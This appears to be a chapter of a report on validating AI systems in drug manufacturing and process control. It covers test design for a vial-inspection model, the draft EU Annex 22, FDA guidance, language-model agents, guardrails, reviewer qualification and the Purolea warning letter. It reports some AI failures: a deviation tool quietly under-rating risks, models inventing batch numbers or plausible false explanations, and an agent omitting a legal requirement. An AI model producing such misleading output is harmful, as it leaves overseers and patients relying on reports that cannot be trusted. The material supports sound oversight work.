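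More sites also expose rare faults earlier. If a fault appears at each plant once in 1,000 days on average, it would take nearly three years to show up at a single plant, but about 20 days to show up at one of fifty. One repair could then protect all fifty. But repairs don't always improve the record. In the road-test data that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses, Cruise's and Pony AI's cars left autonomous mode less often per mile over time, but Zoox's showed no improvement.

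A company with fifty plants can try a change at a few of them, whereas a company with one plant has to risk its whole production. Suppose a faulty update has a 30% chance of being detected at any given plant within a week. A week-long trial would detect it 51% of the time at two plants and 83% of the time at five, with the other 45 plants still running the old version. The five should differ in equipment, products and climate, because similar plants might all lack the condition that triggers the fault.

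## Validating a fixed model for drug production

Suppose a plant fills glass vials with an injectable medicine, and inspectors check every vial by eye. The company wants to replace them with a camera model that rejects vials with any of eight types of defect, such as cracks, glass particles and badly seated stoppers. A fixed model like this is comparatively easy to test, but engineers developed the usual validation methods for processes and programs they understood in detail, so those methods only partly fit a trained model.

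### How manufacturers validate processes and software

Manufacturers validate a drug process in three stages. During design, engineers find out which settings affect the product and choose a range for each. During qualification, they check the equipment and make full-scale batches under the chosen conditions, often three in a row. During continued verification, they keep analysing routine production to see whether the process still behaves as it did. Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues explain in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2025) that this third stage traditionally relied on periodic samples, which can miss small shifts. They estimate that about 20% of manufacturers have no formal programme for it, though their figures come partly from the business and trade press.

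On their own, three good batches show with 95% confidence only that more than 37% of batches will succeed. Manufacturers can accept so few because the design stage gives them physical and chemical reasons to expect later batches to resemble the first three. Nobody has comparable reasons to expect a trained model to detect the next cracked vial, so testing has to supply much more of the evidence.

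The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the rule now in force for software, calls for manufacturers to validate each application and qualify the computers and networks it runs on. A draft revision, also titled *Annex 11*, gives more detail. It comes from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates that keeps its manufacturing guide aligned with the EU's. Under the draft, a manufacturer writes down what the software must do and runs test scripts that it can trace to those requirements. This works well for a rule such as "reject any vial filled below 9.8 millilitres", because a few vials on either side of the limit will test it. It works less well for "reject cracked vials", because cracks vary and a model that catches one may miss another.

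Adam Cross, a director at the software vendor Octave, points out in European Pharmaceutical Review that the existing Annex 11 never required independent test data, explanations of a model's decisions or checks for changes in its inputs. To plan validation, a drug manufacturer can borrow the approach in the FDA's Computer Software Assurance guidance, which is to concentrate testing on functions whose failure could make a product unsafe. The guidance covers medical-device production, so the manufacturer can't rely on it as the rule for its own plant. According to GMP Publishing's *EMA concept paper on the revision of EU GMP Annex 11*, European regulators planned to review an earlier draft of the FDA guidance for possible relevance to Annex 11. Many drug companies also plan software validation with the GAMP guides from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), which added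 a volume on AI in July 2025. These guides are industry advice with no legal force.

The most specific test procedure for the vial model is in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft that covers fixed models with deterministic output and excludes generative AI from critical uses. European and PIC/S inspectors wrote it together, as PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) explains. It drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The target for the final text is the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*, a summary of the European inspectors' work plan. The wording may still change, but a company that starts collecting defective vials now will need most of them under any sensible final version.

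### Intended use, input range and subgroups

The procedure starts with a detailed description of the model's task and of every common and rare variation in its inputs. For the vial model, this covers vial sizes, glass types, liquids, lighting, camera positions and the eight defect types. A subject matter expert in the inspection process has to take responsibility for the description before acceptance testing begins. This guards against using the model on untested inputs, such as a cloudy liquid when every test vial held a clear one.

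Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes such a failure in Pharmaceutical Online. A European drug company had built a tool that read descriptions of deviations and proposed a risk rating, which the quality team then approved. At one site, every rating was medium or low. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool rated deviations low or at most medium, including some that deserved a high rating. Each rating looked plausible to the person approving it, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its training data.

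Next, the manufacturer divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by defect type, severity, production line or site, so that good results on common cases don't hide bad results on rare ones. Suppose the test includes 1,000 defective vials, of which 20 have hairline cracks. A model that misses all 20 and catches the other 980 has a detection rate of 98%, yet it would release every hairline-cracked vial the plant produces.

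The draft permits less testing if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then describe that person's responsibility and monitor their performance as it would for any manual process. At the vial plant, the reduction in testing depends on which vials the person sees. An inspector who sees only rejected vials can correct false rejects but cannot catch defective vials that the model accepted. The company could then reasonably do less testing for false rejects, but it would still need the full test for missed defects.

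### Acceptance criteria

The manufacturer then chooses its performance measures and the results it will accept, again before testing starts. The draft's examples include sensitivity, which here is the share of defective vials the model rejects, and specificity, the share of sound vials it accepts. The draft also mentions accuracy, which would be a poor choice for this plant because, if 0.5% of vials are defective, a model that accepts every vial is 99.5% accurate.

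Setting the criteria before the test prevents people from lowering them to fit a disappointing result. If the model catches 58 of 59 cracked vials, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is at least about 92%, but a manager might well argue that the observed 98% is good enough.

The criteria must also be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. This guards against automation that saves labour by releasing more defective vials. The principle is older than the draft, because the European Commission's 2011 text already says that replacing a manual operation should neither reduce product quality nor increase the overall risk of the process. The draft revision of Annex 11 repeats both points. (Draft Annex 22 refers readers to clause 2.7 of that revision, but the rule is in 2.8, and 2.7 is about security.)

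A single criterion for all defects can break this rule. Suppose the plant's inspectors catch 97% of cracks but only 80% of small glass particles. A detection target of 95% for every type would require much better detection of particles than the inspectors achieve, but would allow worse detection of cracks. The company would therefore have to measure its inspectors' performance on each defect type before setting targets. Published claims can't replace these measurements. Romero-Obon and colleagues, for example, report that deep-learning models have better sensitivity and specificity than older vision software when inspecting injectables, but they give no figures and compare the models with software, not people.

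ISPE (2025) objects in its comments on the draft that AI may change a process so much that nobody can compare the old and new versions directly. This could happen if a camera measured something inspectors had never looked for. It is less of a problem for the eight defect types, because the company can show the same vials to the inspectors and the model.

### How many defective vials the test needs

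The draft requires the test set and each subgroup to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number. The earlier calculation for clean trials provides one. Showing with 95% confidence that the model detects at least 95% of cracked vials takes 59 cracked vials with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Eight defect types therefore need 8 × 59 = 472 defective vials. For 99% detection, each type needs 299, or 2,392 in total. Showing that the model matches inspectors who catch 97% of cracks takes 99 cracked vials, again with no misses.

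Testing eight types does not require a stricter confidence level, because the model has to pass on all of them. A model that detects less than 95% of even one type has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a good model will often fail a test that allows no misses. A company can reduce this risk by using more vials and allowing a few misses, provided it chooses the plan beforehand. All three plans below support a claim of 95% detection with 95% confidence.

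| Vials of each type | Misses allowed per type | Defective vials in total | Chance that a model detecting 99.5% of every type passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 472 | 9% |
| 93 | 1 | 744 | 52% |
| 124 | 2 | 992 | 82% |

The smallest test is therefore worth choosing only if the company expects its model to be nearly perfect. A failed test can cost far more than another 500 vials, because the company has to investigate the failure and probably needs new test vials for the next attempt.

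The number of test vials also grows with every further division. If the plant uses three vial sizes on two production lines, there are 48 combinations of size, line and defect type, and testing 59 vials for each takes 2,832 vials. The draft calls for test data that cover the "full sample space", and ISPE warns that an inspector could take this to mean testing every possible input. ISPE's alternative wording would require relevant common, rare and edge cases. That seems right, as long as the company must explain its choice of cases. For example, it might test hairline cracks separately for each vial size, because curvature affects how cracks reflect light, but test missing caps across all sizes together.

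### The cost of false rejects

The validation criteria must limit false rejects as well as set a detection rate, because a model that rejects every vial detects every defect. In a batch of 100,000 vials with 500 defective, a model with 95% detection and a 2% false-reject rate will reject 475 defective vials and 1,990 sound ones, so about four out of five rejects are good product. If each vial is worth $20, the company throws away almost $40,000 of medicine per batch.

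The company could have inspectors re-examine the rejects and return the sound ones, which would take about ten hours at 15 seconds per vial. But inspectors who recognise 80% of defects would also return about 95 of the 475 defective vials that the model rejected. With the 25 that the model accepted, 120 of the original 500 would get through. Detection would fall to 76%, which is lower than the inspectors would have achieved alone. The real figure depends on whether the inspectors and the model miss the same vials, but re-examining rejects can only reduce detection. The company therefore has to test the camera and the re-inspection together, or discard everything the model rejects.

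False rejects are much easier to test for because sound vials are plentiful. If the model wrongly rejects no more than 37 of 5,000 sound vials, the company can show with 95% confidence that the false-reject rate is below 1%.

### Choosing and labelling the test vials

Test vials must represent the whole intended use, including difficult cases, and the company must record how it chose them. This guards against a test set made up mostly of vials with large, obvious cracks. Test images must also be processed in the same way as images from the production line. If engineers sharpen only the test photographs, the results won't show how the model performs in production. Anyone who removes images from the test must document and justify it, because developers are most tempted to discard blurred photographs of difficult vials.

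Rare defects are hard to collect. If one vial in 100,000 has a certain type of crack, the plant would have to fill about 6 million vials to find 59 examples. The plant could instead damage vials on purpose or insert particles into them. The draft discourages generating test data and calls for full justification if it is done. Its example is generative AI, but the wording could also apply to defects made by hand. A company that makes its own defects should compare them with any real examples it has, because a crack from a laboratory clamp may look different from one caused by a filling needle.

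The labels must also be right. A sound vial wrongly labelled "cracked" can make a perfect model fail a test that allows no misses. Labelling a defective vial as sound is more dangerous. If inspectors alone decide which vials are defective, vials with particles they can't see will be missing from the defective group, and both the inspectors and the model will seem better than they are. The draft suggests checking labels with several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. For small particles, equipment and laboratory tests are clearly better, because several experts may all miss the same particle.

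### Keeping the test independent

The vials used to test the model must not have been used at any stage of building it. Otherwise the model may have memorised particular vials, and its score will be a poor guide to its performance on new ones. The terminology can be confusing. Data scientists use "validation data" to tune a model during development, so those data can't be used in the final test, even though drug manufacturers call that test part of validation. ISPE asked the drafters to rename one of the two.

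The draft applies the rule to physical objects as well as images. If a camera took six pictures of each vial from different angles and the company split the pictures at random, some pictures of the same scratched vial would probably end up in the training data and others in the test data. The draft also requires the company to record when and how often it has used each set of test data. Developers who repair a model after each failed test gradually fit it to the test vials, even if they never train on them directly.

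The strictest rules govern access to the test data. If the company sets these data aside before training, developers must never have had access to them, and the storage system must log everyone who opens or changes them. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the same model. If the organisation is too small for this, they may train it only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. ISPE accepts the principle but would delete the detailed rules because it considers them very difficult to apply. Without them, however, an inspector would have little evidence beyond the developers' word that the test was independent.

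The draft also lets the company comply more simply, by collecting its test vials after training has finished. This suits models built by an equipment supplier, which are common, because the supplier never needs to see the vials. The drug company remains fully responsible for the evidence whoever built the model, so it has good reason to own the test set.

### Running the test

Before the test, the company approves a plan containing the intended use, the criteria, a reference to the test data, each step of the test and how the results will be calculated. During the test, the company must document, investigate and justify every departure from the plan, including any failure to use all the data. This stops someone from ending the test after 59 error-free results when the plan called for 93. The test should also reveal overfitting, where a model has learned details of its training examples that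 do not apply to new ones. A model that catches 99.9% of defects in training and 93% in the test has probably overfitted.

After the test, the company keeps the data, the access records and, where relevant, the vials. If a cracked vial reaches a hospital two years later, investigators can compare it with the vials in the test and find out whether the test missed that kind of crack or the model has since become worse.

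The draft says that the company should investigate and "fully" justify a model's failure, but does not state outright that the model must stay out of use. The revision of Annex 11 allows conditional approval of a system that has missed some criteria, but only if a documented assessment finds that the shortcomings will not affect patients, product quality or data. Such an assessment might excuse a slow report screen, but it seems unlikely to excuse missed cracks, since a cracked vial may no longer be sterile.

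### Checking the model's reasons

A model can pass an independent test for the wrong reason. If the plant photographed all its defective vials on one afternoon under a new, brighter lamp, the model might learn to reject brightly lit vials. If the test photographs came from the same session, the model would score perfectly and then accept nearly every defective vial on the production line.

To catch this, the draft calls for the system to record which input features contributed to each decision, and for reviewers to examine them before approving the results. For images, the usual tool is a heat map that highlights the most influential areas. The draft also names two numerical methods. SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each input feature, and LIME approximates the model near one example with a simpler model that people can read. If the heat map for a cracked vial highlights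 the background, reviewers should reject the result even if the score is good.

A reassuring heat map proves less, because it shows that the model responded to the area around the crack but not whether it will respond to a crack of a different shape. A reviewer who already knows where the crack is may also too readily accept a highlight nearby. A better check on the lamp problem is to photograph sound and defective vials under both lamps and compare the results.

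### Confidence and "undecided" vials

The last part of the test covers the model's confidence score for each decision. Under the draft, the company logs these scores during testing and chooses a threshold below which the model should not decide. If a score is very low, the company should consider letting the model return "undecided" rather than guess, for example when a water droplet on the glass hides part of the vial.

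An inspector can then examine the undecided vials. Suppose that the model rejects 96% of defective vials, marks 3% as undecided and accepts 1%. If inspectors catch 80% of the undecided ones, the whole process detects 98.4% of defective vials. This adds work for inspectors, who have about 1,000 vials to examine in each batch of 100,000 if the model also marks 1% of sound vials as undecided. Unlike re-inspecting rejects, this can improve detection, because inspectors see vials the model might otherwise have accepted.

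The company has to set the confidence threshold and the scoring rule for undecided vials before the final test, so that the model can't score 100% by deciding only the easy cases. The threshold won't catch every error, because a model may give a high confidence score to a kind of defect it has never seen. This is another reason to define the range of inputs carefully at the start.

### The FDA's credibility framework

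In January 2025 the FDA published a draft framework for AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers manufacturing where the model's output bears on drug quality, and excludes drug discovery and tools that only make internal work more efficient. One of its examples, a camera system that checks the fill level of injectable vials, is close to the vial model. Romero-Obon and colleagues still listed the framework as a non-binding draft in December 2025.

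The framework has seven steps, which would apply to the vial plant as follows:

1. State the question, in this case whether a given vial has a defect that should keep it from patients.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence contributes to the answer.
3. Assess the risk from the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible enough for that risk.
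5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

The third step is the main difference from draft Annex 22. A missed crack has the same consequence wherever it happens, but the model's influence varies. If the company relies on the camera alone to decide which vials leave the plant, the model's influence is high. If inspectors also examine a sample from every batch and the company holds the batch when they find a crack, the model's influence is lower, and the company can justify somewhat less evidence. A company whose model proves inadequate can add such an independent check instead of abandoning the model, but the check has to be able to find the failure. A sample of 200 vials from a batch of 100,000 has about a 5% chance of including at least one of 25 missed defects, so it lowers the model's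 influence only slightly.

ISPE prefers a graduated approach like the FDA's and criticises the European draft for dividing uses into critical and non-critical. Its criticism of the boundary is fair, because the draft never defines the "direct impact" that makes a use critical. Within the critical group, the two approaches are closer than ISPE suggests, because under the draft companies also match their work to the risk and may test less where a person makes the decision. A company that sells in both markets would find it simplest to follow the European procedure and use the FDA's assessment of influence and consequence to choose the detection rate and confidence level, which the European text does not specify. CMAC's *Validation & Uncertainty Quantification*, guidance from a university centre for manufacturing research, combines the two approaches in a similar way by deriving fixed acceptance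 criteria from the risk assessment for a stated context of use.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten much more general principles for AI in January 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, they include scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation to deal with problems such as drift. They also call for plain-language information on a model's context of use, performance, limitations and underlying data. For the vial model, that could be a one-page notice at the inspection station listing the eight defect types, the demonstrated detection rate for each, and the untested vial sizes and liquids.

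## Whether language-model agents can be approved for critical drug production

The European draft rules would not allow a company to have a language-model agent investigate why vials crack and adjust the filling line. Draft Annex 22, as PIC/S published it, covers GMP uses that it classes as critical because they have a "direct impact" on patients' safety, the quality of the medicine or the integrity of the data. Under the draft, models that keep learning in use "should not be used" in these applications, and neither should models that may give different outputs for identical inputs. The same wording excludes generative AI and large language models by name. A company may use them in non-critical work if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for making sure the output suits its intended use.

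The draft excludes language models from critical uses by name and makes no exception for any configuration, even one with frozen parameters and repeatable output. A company might argue that such a model avoids both technical objections, and the argument has some force because the draft presents the exclusion as a consequence of those objections. Human review doesn't lift the exclusion, because the draft offers it as the safeguard for non-critical uses only.

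The draft doesn't define "direct impact", so it is less clear which uses are critical. Suppose an agent drafts the specification for a tablet and gets a purity limit wrong. Every batch tested against that limit could be substandard, which suggests the use is critical. But a person has to sign the specification first, so a company could call the agent's impact indirect. If inspectors accepted that, almost any reviewed output would count as non-critical, and the exclusion would apply mainly to agents that act without review. The same uncertainty applies to assistants such as FUJIFILM's GenkiBot, which drafts deviation records for experts to assess.

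The draft never mentions agents. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) concludes that inspectors would have to classify them by the properties the draft does define. An agent built on a language model is generative, and an agent that takes different steps on two runs of the same task has variable output, whatever model it uses. The rules also matter outside Europe, because manufacturers who export to the EU must meet its GMP standards.

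### The dispute over the exclusion

The consultation that drew those 1,300 comments ran from July to October 2025. At a meeting in February 2026, six industry associations set out what they wanted from AI guidance, including permission to use language models in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework". According to the meeting notes published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), regulators had no position yet on the requests and warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context.

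The argument for a risk-based route is that how much a model's output varies is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A deterministic model can give the same wrong answer about the same cracked vial every time. Drug companies also routinely validate processes with variable results. Drapeau gives the example of the cell-based potency assay, which measures a medicine's strength by its effect on living cells and whose results vary from run to run. Laboratories control this variation by setting acceptance limits and checking that each run behaves normally.

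The comparison with assays is limited because scientists know roughly how far an assay's results can vary and in which directions, whereas a language model that has summarised 500 deviations correctly can still invent a batch number in the next summary. A deterministic system is also easier to test, because each test case needs only one run and an inspector can reproduce the result.

The drafting group has taken the industry's argument seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, said in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the group was deciding whether to adjust the text. The change would shift the annex's focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to its impact on patients and products and how a company could reduce the risks.

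EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and the questions it sent to experts appear in *Good manufacturing practice* (2026). EMA asked how reliably guardrails (checks around a model that block or flag bad outputs) can prevent, detect or contain fabricated data, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. If the drafting group thinks there are, the final annex could allow language models in some critical uses and prohibit them in others.

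The workshop's first day was public. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from three industry bodies, EFPIA, PDA and ISPE, were to lead all six topics, so the presentations are likely to reflect what manufacturers want, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but in August Drapeau still described it as forthcoming.

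In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give "early 2027". EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a fourth-quarter target for sending a final text to the European Commission, which is compatible with publication a few months later. Early 2027 is therefore the better date to plan for. Until the annex is published, the exclusion is not in force and could still change.

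### Four controls that are hard to meet

Even if regulators drop the exclusion, a company would still need evidence that its language model works. Drapeau identifies four controls in the draft that are hard to apply to these models: independent test data, explanations of decisions, confidence scores and control over changes. Companies can partly address each one.

The first control requires independent test data, but a drug company can't inspect the enormous amount of text on which a supplier trained its model, so Drapeau considers independence unprovable. Overlap between the training and test data could raise a test score substantially. If a third of the test cases were in the training data and the model gets all of those right, but only 85% of the others, it will score 90%.

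Drapeau's conclusion is too strong for a company's own confidential records. Old deviation reports that never left its systems are very unlikely to be in a supplier's training data. Records written after the model's release would also be suitable test cases, because training had finished by then. But a site with 25 deviations a month needs a year to collect 300 new ones, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. The company must also stop the supplier from training later versions on the company's test cases, either by contract or by running the model on its own computers.

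The second control is explanation, for which the draft has someone review the features behind each decision. The reasons a language model gives are also generated output, and may not be what caused its answer. Drapeau warns that a convincing but false explanation can be worse than none because it creates unjustified confidence.

A company can partly avoid this problem by checking a model's answers instead of its reasons. If a model extracts a purity limit from a laboratory report and cites the page, a person or a simple program can verify the limit without knowing how the model found it. Engineers can also change one fact in a test case and see whether the answer changes. This would probably have exposed the flaw in the deviation tool that rated events as less serious when words such as "sterile" were missing, since removing the word from a serious case would have lowered its rating. Neither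 method works well for open-ended judgements, such as identifying the root cause of a contamination. A reviewer can't confirm the cause by looking it up in a report, and engineers can't vary every fact that might matter.

The third difficulty is confidence scores, which determine when a model should return "undecided". A vial classifier can produce a usable score if engineers check it against known vials. A language model assigns probabilities to its next words, and Drapeau points out that it can give a high probability to a fluent but entirely false statement.

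The company can also run the model several times and send cases where the runs disagree to a person. Suppose the model has to choose between "high" and "low" risk and picks the right answer in 80% of runs on a difficult case. Three independent runs will disagree 48% of the time. But if the model is wrong on every run, as it would be if it had never seen deviations from a packaging site, the runs will agree and the error will go through. A rule outside the model works better here. Software can mark every deviation from an untested site as "undecided" without running the model, although someone has to think of the rule first.

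### When the supplier controls the model

The fourth control is a frozen version. Under the draft, a company must document any change to the model, the system around it or the process it serves, and decide whether to test again. It must also be able to detect unauthorised changes. Many companies reach a language model through a supplier's online service, where the supplier can change the model, the standing instructions that precede each request, or the safety filters. Drapeau argues that a company can't rely on a change-control trigger it can't observe.

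A company can ask its supplier for a fixed, dated version and a contractual promise to give notice of changes. This covers planned updates, but the company has to trust the supplier, and the arrangement lasts only until the supplier retires the version. The company can also check for changes itself by sending the model the same stored cases every day. If a hidden change alters 5% of answers, 59 randomly chosen cases have a 95% chance of revealing it. However, a different answer proves a change only if the unchanged model always repeats its answers exactly. Switching off random sampling helps, but rounding differences can still alter an answer when the supplier's computers process the same case alongside different requests.

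Running the model locally gives much firmer control. Some developers let others download their models, so a company can store the file and check it against a saved digital fingerprint whenever the software starts. It can also keep the same hardware and settings. However, it has to maintain the computers and either forgo the supplier's improvements or repeat its tests to adopt them. It also needs to freeze everything else the agent depends on, including its instructions, its tools and the index it uses to search documents.

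EMA raised related questions at its workshop. For example, it asked how manufacturers can track changes and preserve independent audits when they rely on a cloud-based AI supply chain. Running the model locally resolves much of this, and confidential records can largely meet the need for independent test data. Explanation and confidence are harder to address because freezing a model doesn't make its errors easier to recognise. A company therefore has the strongest case for approval where someone can check the output easily and completely, and the weakest where only the agent's own judgement would reveal a mistake.

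### How much guardrails can add

A guardrail catches only the kinds of error it checks for. Suppose a model writes 1,000 deviation summaries and 40 contain a false statement. A guardrail program compares every batch number, date and measurement with the original records and catches 30. The remaining ten have correct numbers but, for instance, blame the wrong machine. Reviewers who know that software has checked every figure may read the summaries less carefully, so the company can't assume that they will catch these errors at the rate they did without the guardrail.

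If the guardrail consists of written rules, the company can validate it like other software. A second language model could look for subtler errors, such as an unsupported claim about a cause, but the same exclusion would apply to it, and the two models may share blind spots. The company must also decide what to do when a guardrail finds a problem. Blocking a draft document delays it by a few hours, but blocking a command during a live batch may be dangerous unless another controller takes over.

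Guardrails are most convincing when every action they permit is acceptable. Suppose a company has shown that any glucose level between 2 and 4 grams per litre produces good medicine, and separate software rejects set-points outside that range. An agent with variable output could then choose 2.5 one day and 3.5 the next without harming the product. The company would still have to test how quickly the agent may change the level, since cells that tolerate both values may not tolerate rapid switching.

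Releasing a batch is different because there is no safe range. If the evidence is ambiguous, "release" may harm patients and "reject" may cause a shortage, so a guardrail that limits the agent to those two answers prevents neither harm. A sensible risk-based annex could permit the glucose agent, with the range enforced separately, but prohibit agents from releasing batches.

### Qualifying a person together with a system

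Drapeau would qualify a named person to use a named system, at one version, for one task, against criteria set in advance, instead of asking whether a language model can be validated by itself. Before qualifying anyone, the company would have to show that the system can do the task. It would have to reassess the qualification if any of these conditions changed. Being "AI trained" would no longer be enough, and a qualification to check summaries of old deviations would not cover checking an agent's proposed root cause.

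Drapeau's model is the media fill, a test of sterile manufacturing in which operators fill containers with nutrient broth instead of medicine, performing all the normal interventions under representative conditions. If microbes grow in the broth, the combination of people, room and procedure has failed, even if the room passed its own tests. Drapeau has seen a media fill fail because of an operator's technique when nothing was wrong with the equipment.

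Drapeau supports his proposal with the draft's rule that a company may test a model less if it monitors the person who makes the final decision. The company must also keep records of this process, and may have to review every output. He infers that weaker evidence about a model calls for stronger evidence about its reviewer. That is reasonable, but the rule applies only to the fixed, deterministic models the draft covers, so it doesn't permit the language models the draft excludes. Drapeau has a commercial interest in the proposal because he runs a consultancy that advises manufacturers on workforce qualification.

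In a media fill, contamination shows up in the broth whether or not the operator noticed a mistake. A reviewer who misses a false statement in AI output leaves no visible trace, so a company has to plant known errors to test whether its reviewers catch them. Drapeau suggests testing, under realistic time pressure, whether reviewers can detect a fabricated reference, an unsupported causal claim, a materially altered fact and a system that has exceeded its intended use.

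The table shows the estimated work for these four types of error. These estimates assume that a reviewer catches every planted error, that each document takes ten minutes, and that the company has 12 reviewers, three tasks and four new model versions a year. If every reviewer does every task, that makes 144 qualifications a year.

| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Planted errors of each type | Total per qualification | Hours per qualification | Hours per year |
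|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 56 | 9 | about 1,300 |
| 90% | 29 | 116 | 19 | about 2,800 |
| 95% | 59 | 236 | 39 | about 5,700 |

The actual work would be greater, because the test also needs sound documents to catch reviewers who reject everything. The test would also need to allow some misses, because a reviewer who detects 95% of errors has only a 6% chance of finding all 56 in the smallest test. Keeping one model version for a year would cut the work by three-quarters, which is another reason to run a model locally.

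The company could also hide the planted errors in routine work so that reviewers don't search harder than usual, then remove the errors before anyone uses the documents. If a reviewer handles 200 documents a month and 2% contain a planted error, the company needs three and a half months to collect 14 results, even if all the errors are of one type.

### How often reviewers catch errors

The proposal depends on people noticing a machine's mistakes, which automation bias makes less likely. Drapeau supports his warning about this bias with a 2012 systematic review in a medical informatics journal. That review is too old to provide a detection rate for false statements in documents written by today's language models. The experiment with 36 people supervising a coding agent, in which confident participants missed hidden defects, is closer to the task but did not involve quality staff. An approver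 shouldn't assume a detection rate such as 90% until the company has measured it with its own reviewers and documents.

Some errors are almost impossible to spot in a single document, even for a careful reviewer. At the packaging site, reviewers approved all of the deviation tool's ratings until they compared several months of them. The tool also proposed corrective actions. Pharmaceutical Online's account does not identify the type of model, but companies now want language models to do the same work.

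Counting the tool's high-risk ratings could have given reason for concern earlier. If 15% of deviations at comparable sites are high-risk, the chance of 20 in a row without a high rating is about 4%, and the chance of 40 in a row is about 1 in 670. Such a run wouldn't prove that the tool was wrong, since a packaging site may have fewer serious deviations than a sterile one, but it would be a good reason to have someone reclassify those deviations without seeing the tool's answers. A company that qualifies its reviewers should therefore also assign someone to look at their approvals in bulk.

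### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA has already taken action over AI agents in drug manufacturing, although no agent was running a process. In October 2025, its investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic products, including some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The company told them it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the agents had created product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, the documents that define how to make each medicine.

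Purolea had not adequately reviewed the documents its AI agent produced. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. Investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. The company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. Checking the agent's documents one by one might not have revealed this omission, because the reviewer would have needed to know that process validation was compulsory.

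Many of the other failings had little to do with AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes, did not adequately test its ingredients, and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking their reliability. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. James Boiani, a lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, considers the letter a traditional enforcement action that heavily involved AI. The letter is therefore weak evidence about how the FDA would treat a well-run plant with a carefully tested agent.

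Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA's letter reached its owner in April 2026. The FDA gave the company 15 working days to reply and asked which products it had discontinued and how it would verify that those still on sale met their specifications. Purolea must notify the FDA before it resumes production, and the FDA advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. If Purolea then uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

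In context, the sentence is about activities such as writing procedures and specifications, but its wording is broad enough to cover an agent's command to a pump. Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later went further. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports his statement that an expert from the quality unit must authorise any such output "before it can be acted upon". Taken literally, his statement would rule out an agent that acts alone within limits, because the expert would have to authorise each new set-point. However, a warning letter and a reported remark are not regulations, and neither mentions agents that control equipment.

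The FDA has not explained how thorough the review must be. National Law Review suggests that less review could be needed as a company shows that its tool is more reliable, which would reward good validation. Without such a rule, quality staff have reason to review everything, since they may be held responsible for what they miss. For now, a company in the United States can use a language model to draft GMP documents if its quality unit checks them properly. A company that wants an agent to change a validated process without individual approval should ask the FDA before building one.

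## Keeping a learned controller within safe limits in cooling plants and chemical works

A learned controller that adjusts a cooling plant every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Having an expert authorise each one, as the FDA seems to want for AI output in drug plants, would remove most of the benefit. Engineers can instead let the learned controller look for the settings that save the most energy, while fixed limits, a conventional controller and automatic shutdowns keep the plant safe. The safety evidence then mainly concerns these simpler, separate safeguards, which engineers can inspect and test by established methods.

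### One control cycle

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such controller in detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested it on working chillers, the machines that cool the water a building uses for air conditioning. The controller, BCOOLER, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and measuring the results. Every five minutes it goes through these steps:

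1. It takes 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of machines running.
2. It keeps only combinations that satisfy 59 fixed limits on the settings. For example, the chilled-water set-point must be between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C).
3. Ten neural networks predict how each combination would affect energy use and 24 limited measurements over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER discards combinations that it predicts would break a limit.
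4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of cycles it tries a promising but less certain one, to gather data.
5. The building's own management system checks the choice, may alter it, and passes the set-points to the ordinary controllers that run the equipment.
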